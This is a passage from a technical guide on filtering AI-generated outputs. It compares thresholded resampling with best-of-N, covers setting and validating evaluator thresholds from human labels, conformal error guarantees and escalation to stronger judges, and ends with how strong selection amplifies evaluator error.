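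These comparisons treat a bad output as no worse than no output. If bad outputs do harm, the strict filter becomes the better choice with fewer draws. With three draws, it loses 14 percentage points of good outputs and avoids 13 points of bad ones, so it is better if the harm from a bad output is even slightly greater than the benefit of a good one.

### Why hard prompts collect the bad outputs

If only 10 per cent of candidates are acceptable, the ceilings of the same two filters fall to 25 and 53 per cent. The strict filter then needs between 10 and 11 draws on average to pass one candidate, and almost half of the candidates it passes are bad.

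Now suppose that a pipeline with the strict filter handles 100 prompts, 80 with p = 0.6 and 20 with p = 0.1.

| Maximum draws per prompt | Good outputs | Bad outputs | Share of bad outputs from hard prompts |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 25.0 | 2.5 | 36% |
| 3 | 54.1 | 5.9 | 42% |
| 10 | 80.1 | 10.9 | 55% |
| No limit | 85.5 | 14.5 | 65% |

Removing the limit of ten draws adds 5.5 good outputs and 3.6 bad ones, and nearly all the extra bad ones come from hard prompts. Easy prompts leave the loop early with good outputs, while hard ones stay in it until the filter accepts a bad output by mistake. The limit therefore controls how many doubtful outputs the pipeline releases, as well as preventing an endless loop. Giving up on a prompt is part of the design, and the pipeline can pass an abandoned prompt to a person or a stronger generator.

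Average success rates hide this. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers correctly in an average of 27 per cent of attempts on a set of 128 competition mathematics problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would produce at least one right answer for 96 per cent of them. Iyengar calculated 61 per cent from the measured rate for each problem. The figure is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

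A second generator often does poorly on the same prompts as the first. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual problems had a correlation of 0.80. If their failures had been independent, mixing the two models would have added 5 percentage points to the share of problems with a right answer, but the actual gain was 1.6 points.

### When to stop trying

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) is an influential warning about redrawing. Its generators are now old, but the argument doesn't depend on the model. The generators wrote short programs for HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, and the exercises' original tests filtered them. A much larger set of tests then showed which of the accepted programs were right.

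The researchers scored a correct program as 1, a wrong program that passed the filter as a negative number, and returning no program as 0, with no penalty for compute. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the value of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama models in the comparison. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero.

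The share of wrong programs among those accepted rose with the number of attempts. The attempts were independent, but the tasks still unsolved after several attempts were mostly hard. The rise was steep for some models and gradual for others, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. Wrong programs that passed also tended to be less readable than right ones, for example because they ignored the requested naming style.

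Stroebl and colleagues also built a simple model that treats every task as either easy or hard and can serve as a stopping rule. For Llama 3.1 8B, 58 per cent of tasks are easy, with a success rate of 87 per cent per attempt, and the rest are hard, with a success rate of 13 per cent. The tests accept every correct program and 25 per cent of incorrect ones.

A rejection is evidence that the task is hard. The tests reject an attempt with probability 0.75 × 0.13 = 0.0975 on an easy task and 0.75 × 0.87 = 0.6525 on a hard one. After one rejection, the probability that the task is easy falls from 58 per cent to

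(0.58 × 0.0975) / (0.58 × 0.0975 + 0.42 × 0.6525) = 17 per cent.

Repeating this calculation gives the chances for each further attempt:

| Attempt | Chance that the task is easy | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Highest cost at which the attempt is worthwhile |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 58% | 56% | 11% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 17% | 26% | 19% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 3% | 15% | 21% | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 13% | 22% | 0.6 |

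The last column shows the chance of a right program divided by the chance of a wrong one. The pipeline should stop after two attempts if a bad output does as much harm as a good one does good, and after one if the harm is twice as great. A designer can replace the numbers with estimates from another pipeline. Including the cost of compute would lower the limit further.

The ceiling also limits how far a cheap model can replace an expensive one. If the cheap model's accepted programs are correct less often than a single unfiltered attempt by the expensive model, drawing more samples will not make the cheap model as accurate. This was true of several models in the study when compared with GPT-4o.

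Iyengar's later results seem to conflict with this, but both findings can be true because they measure different things. Stroebl's team found that a larger share of the weaker models' *accepted* programs were wrong, while Iyengar found that a larger share of the stronger models' *wrong* programs were accepted. The tests accepted 31 per cent of GPT-4o's wrong programs but only 1.5 per cent of those from Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model, which Iyengar presents as a replication of the 2024 finding. If a weak model is right 10 per cent of the time, a strong one is right 90 per cent of the time, and the tests accept every right program, then at Iyengar's two rates 12 per cent of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 3 per cent of the strong model's.

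For evaluators that give a score, setting a separate threshold for each generator may solve part of this problem. Iyengar compared wrong mathematics answers from a large and a small Llama model. When both generators had the same threshold, 16 of 19 scoring models accepted more of the large model's wrong answers than of the small model's. When each generator's threshold was set to accept 90 per cent of its right answers, 9 of the 19 did.

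### Dividing a budget among prompts

When a pipeline has many prompts and a limited budget, its designers must also decide which prompts get more attempts. Giving the hardest prompts the most attempts often wastes compute. If each attempt at a prompt succeeds with probability p, the chance that k attempts fail and the next one succeeds is p(1 − p)^k. After three attempts, a fourth adds 0.001 to the chance of success if p is 0.9, 0.105 if p is 0.25, and 0.010 if p is 0.01. This gain is largest for prompts of intermediate difficulty, at p = 1/(k + 1).

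*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) tested rules that give harder problems more attempts, using stored answers to mathematics and code problems. The budget was fixed in advance at 16 attempts per problem. The best rule achieved at least half of the possible gain over an equal split on problem sets that the models solved fairly often. On hard sets it achieved at most 13 per cent, even though it was given the true success rate for every problem.

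When a filter can confirm success, the pipeline can instead give every unsolved prompt one attempt in turn. Bae found no better policy unless the pipeline had information about which prompts were solvable. The most useful information was a related model's past success rate on the same problems. On the hardest set, using that rate raised the share of problems solved by Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, from 14 to 27 per cent. Difficulty ratings that strong language models based only on the problem text added at most 1.7 points for the Pythia models.

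A pipeline that reruns the same prompts after every model update could therefore save compute by keeping a log of past results. But the log shouldn't fully determine how many attempts each prompt gets. On an easier set, the solve rate of one policy that relied on past success rates was up to 10.9 points lower than with equal turns, because the policy withheld attempts from the few problems that still needed them.

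This kind of planning also needs a filter that rarely accepts wrong answers. In the run that tested filter errors, the gain for Pythia-1.4B was 11.1 points with a perfect filter, 6.7 with a false acceptance rate of 2 per cent and 0.6 with a rate of 5 per cent. Each false acceptance leaves a prompt with a wrong answer, removes it from the queue and frees its remaining attempts for other prompts. At 5 per cent, hardly any prompts were left when the budget ran out, so the order in which the pipeline tried them made little difference. Rejecting 20 per cent of right answers did no damage. This evidence comes from tasks with definite right answers, and Bae makes no claims about open-ended writing.

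### Choosing between a threshold and best-of-N

The lenient and strict filters could be the same evaluator with two thresholds. Plotting T against F for every threshold gives the evaluator's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the filter accepts almost nothing, and ends at the top right, where it accepts everything. The AUROC used in earlier sections is the area under this curve.

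The curve is concave if it rises steeply at first and then only flattens. A higher score then always indicates a better chance that the candidate is acceptable.

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the ROC curve to compare best-of-N with thresholded resampling, which stops at the first candidate that passes. If a share s of candidates pass, resampling takes 1/s draws on average, and its success rate equals the filter's precision.

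If the curve is concave, thresholded resampling provably succeeds at least as often as best-of-N with the same average number of draws. Resampling stops as soon as it finds a high-scoring candidate, so it can use the saved draws on runs that start badly, whereas best-of-N uses the same number of draws on every run.

To see the size of the difference, suppose an evaluator gives one of three grades. The strict filter above accepts only the top grade, and the lenient one also accepts the middle grade. For a prompt with p = 0.6, the success rates are as follows:

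| Average draws | Thresholded resampling | Best-of-N |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 85% | 77% |
| 3 | 93% | 84% |
| Limit | 94% | 94% |

The resampling filter accepts every top-grade candidate and a random share of the middle-grade ones, so that it averages exactly two or three draws. Resampling reaches its limit of 94 per cent at an average of just over three draws, while best-of-N is still at 93 per cent with ten.

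Both methods have the same limit because both end up choosing among the highest-scoring candidates. If m is the slope of the ROC curve where it leaves the origin,

limit = mp / (mp + 1 − p).

In the example, m is 0.5/0.05, or 10, so the limit is 6/6.4, or 94 per cent. If some threshold accepts some of the good candidates and none of the bad ones, the curve starts above the origin and the limit is 100 per cent.

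A small trial can't reveal this limit, because performance with few draws depends on the top right of the curve, where the filter is lenient, while performance with many draws depends on the bottom left, where it is strict. Suppose a designer has tested only lenient thresholds, the strictest of which has T = 0.9 and F = 0.3. If the rest of the curve is a straight line to the origin, stricter thresholds will never raise success above 82 per cent. If a stricter threshold accepts half the good candidates and no bad ones, success could reach 100 per cent. Both curves are concave and fit the trial results equally well.

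Dorner and colleagues saw this happen with real evaluators. They had Qwen3-1.7B answer GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, with the 4B and 32B versions of Qwen3 as evaluators. Accuracy was the same with either evaluator when there were few draws, but diverged as the number of draws grew. They also confirmed that resampling did better than best-of-N at low compute and that the difference disappeared at higher compute. They capped resampling at 25 draws and counted a question with no accepted answer as wrong.

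A very strict threshold may be of little use on hard prompts. Bae used graduate-level science questions that a small Llama model usually got wrong, and set the threshold to let through 1 per cent of wrong answers. With one scoring model, only 3 per cent of right answers passed. If every question had the average success rate of 12 per cent, the pipeline would need about 80 draws per accepted answer, and only 29 per cent of accepted answers would be right.

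Thresholded resampling also takes a varying number of draws, and the pipeline has to wait for each score before deciding whether to draw again. The comparison can also turn out differently when both methods have the same *maximum* number of draws. For the software issues, Iyengar found that choosing the highest-scoring fix beat every fixed threshold with two or more attempts, partly because a threshold sometimes left an issue with no fix. Best-of-N with a minimum score therefore seems better when users need an answer within a fixed time, and resampling is more suitable for a batch job with no time limit.

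### When extra judge calls make things worse

A pipeline can also use its compute to judge each candidate several times and take a majority vote. Because judges share errors (see the section on self-grading), this can raise F as well as T. Iyengar shows that extra calls lower the precision ceiling exactly when they increase F by a larger factor than T.

For example, suppose that 40 per cent of candidates are right, and that the judge always accepts 90 per cent of these and always rejects the other 10 per cent. Among the wrong candidates, 60 per cent are convincing and pass 75 per cent of calls, and the other 40 per cent pass 5 per cent of calls. With one call, T is 0.9, F is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.47, and the ceiling is 56 per cent. With a majority over many calls, the convincing wrong candidates always pass and the other wrong ones never do, so F rises to 0.6, T stays at 0.9, and the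 ceiling falls to 50 per cent.

Iyengar tested this on stored verdicts from eight judge models, picking a judge at random for each call. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, going from one call to nine raised T from 0.931 to 0.955 and F from 0.507 to 0.534. F rose by the larger factor because a third of the wrong answers had passed at least six of the eight judges. The ceiling fell on 61 per cent of the problems, but the share of problems that ended with a right answer changed by only −0.3 to +0.1 points, so the extra calls were mostly a waste of money.

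On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine calls lowered F by a quarter and raised T by 7 per cent. Success rose by 1.2 points with four draws per question, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. Whether extra calls help therefore depends on the task. A designer can find out by measuring T and F on a set of labelled outputs, first with one call and then with a majority vote.

### Planning from a labelled pilot

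Iyengar's SPLIT method chooses all these settings together. It starts from a pilot with typically 8 to 64 candidates for each of a set of prompts. Each candidate has a label for whether it is right and the evaluator's verdict or score. SPLIT uses these data to estimate how difficulty and the evaluator's errors vary between prompts. It then predicts the success rate of every combination of generator, number of draws, number of judge calls and threshold that fits the budget, and picks the best one.

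In tests on prompts outside the pilot, the best version of SPLIT for each task came within about 0.8 percentage points of the best setting in hindsight. Every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short of that setting in at least one case. Always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on one set of mathematics problems, mainly because small budgets were not enough for even one of that model's answers. Always using nine judge calls was never the best choice.

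Averaging the evaluator's error rates over all prompts led to worse thresholds and inaccurate predictions. On the software issues, a version of SPLIT that used a single average for T scored 2.4 points below the best thresholds, compared with 0.3 for a version that let both error rates vary between issues. The evaluator was more lenient on easy issues, which the averages did not reflect. On GPQA, the predicted gain from nine judge calls at 64 draws, based on average rates, was 10.0 points, about twice the real gain.

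A designer can do a rough version of this by hand. They first group the pilot prompts by how often the generator succeeds on them. Then they estimate p, T and F for each group at several thresholds using human labels, as the next section explains. Finally, they put these values into the success formula for each possible number of draws and average the results across groups, weighted by group size.

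The predictions are better for choosing between settings than for forecasting success. On the mathematics problems, with a simulated filter, SPLIT's largest prediction error averaged 11.1 points, but its chosen settings were only 0.5 points below the best. Most of the error affected every setting alike, so it didn't change their ranking. The pilot also has to resemble the real workload, so a new kind of prompt requires a new pilot, just as a new generator does.

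Another approach is to skip the formula, measure best-of-N success for every N up to some maximum, and choose from the resulting curve. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, calculated how many answers this requires for 100 questions and up to 64 draws. Generating 64 answers per question, or 6,400 in all, gives an unbiased estimate of every point on the curve. But the highest of 64 noisy points may be high by chance, so a reliable choice requires margins of error that hold for all 64 points at once. With 95 per cent confidence and a margin of about 3 percentage points, a standard design needs 192,000 answers.

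Many of those answers are needed because the questions differ from one another, but these differences don't matter if the list of questions is fixed. Sarkar and Baichoo reached the same precision with 79,133 answers by asking every question in each round of testing.

Few designers need to know the exact peak. Across 185 sets of stored scores, the median curve was within about 3 points of its best value by the tenth draw, so a cap of around ten seems a sensible starting point for best-of-N, with a lower cap if bad outputs would do serious harm. A designer with reliable margins of error can choose the smallest N whose lower limit is within an acceptable distance of the highest upper limit on the curve.

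## Setting the threshold from human judgements

The planning methods in the previous section need the true and false acceptance rates at each threshold, and those have to come from people's judgements. A score of 8 might mean that people accept 93 per cent of such outputs with one evaluator and only 60 per cent with another. To find out, a designer can follow these steps:

1. Write the question that people will answer about each output.
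2. Sample outputs across the whole range of scores, including some that the filter would reject.
3. Have at least two people judge each output without seeing its score.
4. Measure how often those people agree.
5. Plot the share of outputs they accept against the score.
6. Choose the threshold.
7. Confirm it on fresh labels.

### Collecting the labels

The question put to raters should match the filter's decision. "Would you publish this recording as it is?" gives a yes or no that the designer can compare directly with the filter's pass or fail, whereas a mark out of ten would need its own threshold. The instructions should also settle foreseeable borderline cases, such as a correct reading with a faint click at the end. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) gives examples where even ratings of helpfulness or factual accuracy have several correct answers, depending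 on how the rater interprets the instructions.

A random sample with one output per prompt is the simplest to analyse, but it will contain few outputs with rare scores. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) avoided this problem by sampling 15 answers from each of nine models, spread evenly across the judge's score levels. The experts who checked the answers saw neither the judge's verdict nor the model's name.

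An even sample has a different mix of scores from the pipeline's real output, so the designer has to weight the results. Suppose 90 per cent of accepted outputs score 8 and the rest score 9, and people reject 6 of the 50 sampled outputs that score 8 and 1 of the 50 that score 9. The raw share of bad outputs in the sample is 7 per cent, but the weighted share is 0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 2%, or 11 per cent. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that this weighting works even if the scores are badly calibrated, as long as the sampling within each score band is random.

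Raters who can see a high score may look less carefully for faults, which would make the filter seem better than it is. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, is planned around 25 judgements an hour. At that rate the work is manageable, since two people would each need 16 hours to judge 400 outputs. Long recordings would take more time.

Raw agreement between raters can be misleading if they accept nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

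κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two raters each accept 70 per cent of outputs and agree on 85 per cent. Chance agreement is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so κ is 0.27/0.42, or 0.64. If both accept 95 per cent and agree on 90 per cent, κ is slightly below zero, because they never rejected the same output. Kappa can also compare an evaluator with people, as *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) did with three language models and 19 students who rated answers to mathematics problems.

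### A worked example

Suppose that people have labelled a random sample of 400 outputs, and that a third person has settled any disagreements. Grouping the outputs by score gives the numbers for the plot:

| Score | Outputs | Accepted by people | Share accepted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Below 7 | 140 | 59 | 42% |
| 7 to below 8 | 110 | 80 | 73% |
| 8 to below 9 | 110 | 102 | 93% |
| 9 or above | 40 | 39 | 98% |

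The share rises steeply up to a score of 8 and only slightly after that. If the plot were flat, no threshold would help, and the designer would need a different evaluator.

The next table shows how many outputs would pass at each threshold. The true acceptance rates in the last column are out of the 280 outputs that people accepted.

| Threshold | Pass | Bad | Observed bad share | 95% upper bound | True acceptance rate |
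|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 | 260 | 39 | 15% | 19% | 79% |
| 8 | 150 | 9 | 6% | 10% | 50% |
| 9 | 40 | 1 | 2.5% | 11% | 14% |

The upper bound allows for luck in the sample. If b of n passing outputs are bad, the one-sided 95 per cent bound is the share u at which b or fewer bad outputs would turn up only 5 per cent of the time:

Σ C(n, i) uⁱ(1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to b.

For the threshold of 9, this becomes (1 − u)⁴⁰ + 40u(1 − u)³⁹ = 0.05, which gives u = 0.113.

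The strictest threshold has the lowest observed share of bad outputs, but its upper bound is higher than the bound for a threshold of 8. It may well be the safest, but 40 outputs are too few to show it. If 4 of 150 outputs scoring 9 or above had been bad, the upper bound would have been about 6 per cent.

A common aim is to accept as many outputs as possible while keeping the error rate among them below a target. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) states this aim formally. In the table, a threshold of 8 meets a target of 12 per cent. Lowering it to 7 would add 110 outputs, of which 27 per cent are bad. The overall error rate would be 15 per cent, which is lower because it also counts the better outputs that score 8 or more.

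### Trying many thresholds on the same labels

Each bound in the table has a 5 per cent chance of being too low. When a designer tries 20 thresholds and picks the best-looking one, the chance that at least one bound is too low would be 64 per cent if the tests were independent. The real chance is smaller because the thresholds share most of their outputs, but it can still be well above 5 per cent.

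The problem is worse if the designer ignores the bounds and uses the observed error rate. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had GPT-4-turbo choose the better of two summaries and kept only the verdicts that met a confidence threshold. They used 500 labelled pairs to find the most lenient threshold at which the model disagreed with people less than 10 per cent of the time. On new pairs, that threshold met the target in only 47.5 per cent of 1,000 runs. This is about what one would expect, because a threshold that only just meets the target on the labelled pairs is roughly as likely to miss it as to meet it on new ones.

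One remedy is to divide the 5 per cent among the thresholds. With three thresholds, each gets 1.67 per cent, and the bounds rise to about 20, 12 and 14 per cent. Adding more thresholds loosens the bounds further.

Jung and colleagues instead used fixed-sequence testing. The designer tests thresholds in order from strictest to most lenient, stops at the first whose bound exceeds the target, and uses the last one that passed. Every test can use the full 5 per cent, because the procedure can choose a threshold that is too lenient only if it wrongly passes the first such threshold.

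In the example, with a target of 12 per cent, the procedure passes 9 and 8, fails 7, and chooses 8. With a target of 11 per cent, it stops immediately because the bound for 9 is 11.3 per cent. Starting at 8 would have worked, but only if the designer had chosen that starting point before seeing the labels. *I-CALM* (2026) describes a version that divides the permitted chance of error among several starting points chosen in advance.

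In Jung's test, a system of three judges with fixed-sequence testing met the target in 90.8 per cent of runs, compared with the guaranteed 90 per cent. It gave verdicts on 55.7 per cent of pairs, compared with 57.7 per cent for GPT-4-turbo under the naive rule, so the extra reliability reduced coverage only slightly.

### Confirming the choice

Checking the threshold on fresh labels is simpler because only one threshold is left to test. The new sample should come from the outputs the complete pipeline releases, after any redraws or best-of-N selection, because labels on single draws can understate the share of bad outputs from hard prompts.

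The sample also has to be large enough. Suppose the true share of bad outputs at a threshold of 8 is 6 per cent, and the designer wants to show that it is below 10 per cent. With 150 fresh outputs, the upper bound stays below 10 per cent only if at most 8 are bad, and the chance of that is about 45 per cent. With 300 outputs, up to 21 can be bad, and the chance rises to about 80 per cent.

A stricter target allows far fewer bad outputs in the sample. To show that fewer than 5 per cent of released outputs are bad, a designer needs a sample of 59 with none bad, or 93 with one bad.

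### Methods that promise a bounded error rate

Conformal methods use labelled examples to choose a pipeline's settings so that the error rate on new cases stays within a limit. They work even with an inaccurate evaluator, but the pipeline will then reject more outputs.

*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to repeated sampling. Its pipeline draws up to 20 outputs per prompt, discards those that are too poor or too similar to earlier ones, and stops when the confidence score of the collected set is high enough. The method tests many combinations of cut-offs for quality, similarity and confidence on labelled prompts, correcting for the number of tests, and picks an efficient combination from those that pass. If none passes, it returns no setting.

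The guarantee is that, with a chosen confidence such as 95 per cent, at least a fraction 1 − ε of new prompts will get a set containing at least one acceptable output. If each draw succeeded independently with probability 0.3 and ε were 0.1, seven draws would be enough, since 1 − 0.7⁷ is 0.92. This guarantee suits a tool that offers a person several drafts. The set can still contain many bad outputs, so a pipeline that publishes one output automatically needs a limit on those instead.

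The experiments used automatic metrics rather than human judgements to label outputs as acceptable. For example, a news summary was acceptable if its overlap with a human-written one reached a certain level. The guarantee therefore applies to acceptability as measured by the metric, and a designer who wants a guarantee about human acceptance has to use human labels.

A later method limits the average share of answers with errors, but counts a refusal as error-free. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) had a model write biographies and solve mathematics problems, and used GPT-4o's confidence in each claim to select whole answers. The method met its targets, but when it did not refuse, its biographies were slightly less likely to be entirely true than those from an older method that deletes doubtful claims.

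Suppose a pipeline refuses to answer 80 of 100 prompts and gives bad answers to 10 of the other 20. Its error rate is 10 per cent over all prompts but 50 per cent over the answers that people see. A designer should check which of these rates a guarantee covers. Emmenegger's labels also came from a language model, GPT-5.4, so these results provide little evidence about human acceptance.

Methods also differ in whether their guarantee applies to the particular threshold the designer ends up using. Jung's method guarantees that a chosen share of labelled sets, such as 90 per cent, will produce a threshold that meets the target error rate. Other methods guarantee only that the error rate meets the target on average over many labelled sets, so the error rate at a particular threshold can exceed it.

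Even an average guarantee can fail if the threshold is chosen carelessly. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examines a published rule that picks the most lenient threshold that looks safe on the labelled data. In a constructed case with 25 labelled outputs and a target error rate of 20 per cent, the rule's exact error rate is 20.8 per cent.

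The new method first finds a cautious threshold on one set of labels, then uses another set to relax it by a limited amount. On one set of common-sense questions, where up to 20 per cent of accepted answers were allowed to be wrong, it accepted 77.5 per cent of Qwen2.5-32B's answers, and 7.8 per cent of those were wrong. The older rule accepted almost everything with an error rate of 16 per cent, which was within the limit, so the new method gave up many usable answers in return for its guarantee. On trivia questions, it accepted only 0.4 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers, compared with 34.7 per cent under the older rule.

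Simpler tests like those Quach's team used accepted more answers than Wang's method in 51 of 60 comparisons, although they control the error rate in a different sense. A designer could reasonably start with fixed-sequence testing and try a more elaborate method only if fixed-sequence testing rejects too many answers.

All these guarantees assume that future outputs resemble the labelled ones. Some methods require independent draws from the same source, while others need only exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the labelled and future cases together wouldn't change their joint distribution. *SCOPE* (2026), a method for pairwise judging, notes that its bound holds however weak the judge is, as long as the data are exchangeable. A new generator, a new judge prompt or a different group of users can break the assumption, which is one reason to keep labelling outputs after launch.

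A threshold may still work after small changes in the outputs it filters. When Jung and colleagues chose their thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from others, the method still met its target in more than 90 per cent of runs. Both sets of answers came from the same collection of conversations, so the test doesn't cover new kinds of prompts. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) warns against treating such guarantees as certificates of correctness. A 5 per cent limit on errors applies to accepted outputs as a whole, and the error rate can be much higher for a difficult subject.

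### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge or a person

A pipeline can send uncertain outputs for another check instead of rejecting every output below the threshold. In the worked example, it could accept scores of 8 and above, reject those below 7, and have a person review the 110 outputs in between. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, the pipeline releases 230 outputs, of which 9 are bad. The true acceptance rate rises from 50 to 79 per cent and the bad share falls from 6 to 4 per cent, but a person has to review 28 per cent of outputs.

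In Jung's system, a cheap model judges each case first. If its confidence does not exceed its threshold, the case passes to a stronger model with its own threshold. If the last model's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict. The system uses the labelled data to set every model's threshold, so the guarantee covers the whole chain.

The system was set a target of 80 per cent agreement with people when comparing pairs of chatbot answers. It judged 77.6 per cent of the pairs and agreed with people on 80.2 per cent of those. Using GPT-4 on every pair gave 77.8 per cent agreement and cost about five times as much. The comparison favours the system because it could skip the hardest pairs. A pipeline would have to send those pairs to people or reject them.

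The chain needs a good measure of confidence. Judges are overconfident, so accepting verdicts with a stated probability of 85 per cent or more doesn't work. With GPT-4, this rule met an 85 per cent target in only 0.1 per cent of runs. Jung's team instead prompted each judge up to five times, each time with different examples of human preferences, and averaged the probabilities. On one dataset, this cut GPT-4's average calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095. Examples with random labels cut it to 0.113, so most of the improvement may come from varying the prompt rather than from imitating particular people.

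To decide how many cases people should review, *ACT as Human* (2025) recommends measuring the automatic labeller's error rate and planning for human review of that share of cases, plus a margin because the model that picks out doubtful cases will miss some errors. In its experiments, a 10 per cent margin almost removed the loss of performance from these missed errors on four of six datasets.

### What a check of 100 items supports

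Some datasets contain thousands of automatically accepted items, of which people have checked only a few. In *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a set of 28,683 test items, each with a good and a deliberately flawed response to the same request. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the responses, GPT-4.1 checked them against a rubric, and Gemini revised them until they passed. People checked 100 random items and agreed with the pipeline's labels on 92 per cent of them.

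The 95 per cent interval for that agreement is roughly 85 to 96 per cent. If the human judgements were right, between about 1,150 and 4,300 items have a wrong label. This error rate may be low enough for comparing models on average, which was the dataset's purpose, but a publisher releasing items individually would probably want fewer errors.

The check provides even weaker evidence about each subject. The items cover medicine, law and finance, complex instructions, and creative writing. About 13 per cent are medical, so a random sample of 100 would contain about 13 medical items. Even if people had agreed with all 13 labels, the upper bound on the share of wrong medical labels would be about 21 per cent.

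The human judges also saw only items that had passed the filter, so the check measures precision but not how many good responses the filter rejected. Narrowing the interval to about 2 percentage points either side of 92 per cent would take around 700 checked items, almost regardless of the dataset's size.

### When people disagree

When raters disagree, the designer should first check whether the question is unclear. If one rater rejects a recording because of background noise and another ignores the noise, the designer should decide whether noise matters, rewrite the instructions and have people label the affected outputs again. Using a third rater to settle each case would not prevent later raters from disagreeing for the same reason.

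Some disagreement will remain because people have different tastes. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) gives the example of how funny an invented acronym is, which reasonable people often disagree about. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) argues that such variation isn't necessarily noise to remove. The designer can record the share of people who accept each output and decide how large that share must be for the output to pass. A majority may be enough for a joke, while a safety announcement might need to be clear to every rater.

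Human agreement also limits what a designer can expect from the filter. If two careful people agree on only 85 per cent of outputs, an evaluator that agrees with one of them 85 per cent of the time does about as well as a person. A higher target makes sense only for outputs on which people mostly agree. Jung's system partly picks out such outputs. On average, 90 per cent of people shared the majority view on the pairs it judged, compared with 82 per cent on those it left undecided.

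The best number of raters depends on the task. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), where paid online workers evaluated explanations of a neural network, two ratings per item gave the lowest error for most budgets under one method of combining ratings, and a single rating was best under another. More subjective tasks may need far more raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) estimated that detecting differences in toxicity ratings works best with 9 raters per item, or 20 when the analysis accounts for individual raters' habits.

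Two raters, with a third to settle disagreements, seem a sensible start for choosing a threshold. If the first two still disagree often after the instructions are clear, collecting ten or more ratings for each of a small set of outputs would show how divided people are.

### Different thresholds for different groups

A single threshold can hide a poor result for a small group. Suppose 90 per cent of accepted recordings are in English and 5 per cent of those are bad, while the rest are in German and 30 per cent of those are bad. Only 7.5 per cent of all accepted recordings are bad. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that a single pair of true and false acceptance rates mixes cases of different difficulty. The designer should therefore plot human acceptance separately for each language, speaker and type of prompt.

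A separate threshold is useful if the evaluator ranks a group's outputs accurately but scores them too high or too low. For example, if listeners accept recordings in a regional accent as often as other recordings but the evaluator gives them lower scores, a lower threshold for that accent would let more of the good ones through. If the evaluator can't distinguish good recordings from bad ones in that accent, the pipeline needs another evaluator or human review.

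Generators can differ in the same way. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, the judge rated GPT outputs an average of 0.33 points higher than humans did, and Claude outputs 0.16 points higher. Using the same threshold for both would slightly favour the GPT outputs.

Each separate threshold needs enough labels. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) reports accuracy for categories of 159 and 183 items with margins of error of about 6 to 8 percentage points, so smaller differences between such groups could easily be due to chance. *IdeaLens* (2026), which detects AI-generated ideas in text, sets a threshold only if the data can be expected to contain at least 25 false positives. With 10,000 human-written documents for each text format, it could set separate thresholds for false positive rates down to 0.25 per cent.

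Under the same rule, a filter with a false acceptance rate of 5 per cent would need 500 unacceptable outputs for each group. Few pipelines will have that many for every language or speaker. Sharing a threshold among groups with similar plots is more practical. If a group's plot looks different, people can review its outputs until there are enough labels to set a separate threshold.

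## What happens when selection is intensified or accepted outputs become training data

A filter that works well on ordinary outputs can fail under stronger selection. An output can get a high score because it is good or because the evaluator overrated it, and stronger selection favours both kinds of output. This applies to drawing more candidates, raising the threshold, revising a text until its score goes up, and training the generator on its accepted outputs.

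### Quality, error and the highest score

A simple model of the problem is score = quality + error, where quality is measured in standard deviations from the generator's average. A random output therefore has an expected quality of 0.

In the thin-tailed case, very large errors almost never happen. If quality and error are independent, follow normal curves and both average zero, then

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

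With equal variances, a candidate that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. Each additional point of score raises expected quality by half a point.

In the heavy-tailed case, very large errors are rare but far more common than candidates of very high quality. As a simplified example, suppose an evaluator scores 99 per cent of candidates exactly right and makes a huge error in favour of the other 1 per cent. If these errors vary enough in size, the candidate with the largest one wins regardless of its quality. The expected quality of the winner is then 0.99^N times that of the best of N candidates.

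| Candidates | Quality of the winner, thin-tailed error | Quality of the winner, heavy-tailed error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 30 | 1.44 | 1.51 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| 300 | 2.03 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.00 |

The heavy-tailed evaluator picks better outputs with 10 or 30 candidates because it is right about nearly all of them. Its results are best with a little over 20 candidates, and with 1,000 its choice is no better than a random output. A designer could easily miss its rare errors, since a random sample of 100 labelled outputs has a 37 per cent chance of containing none.

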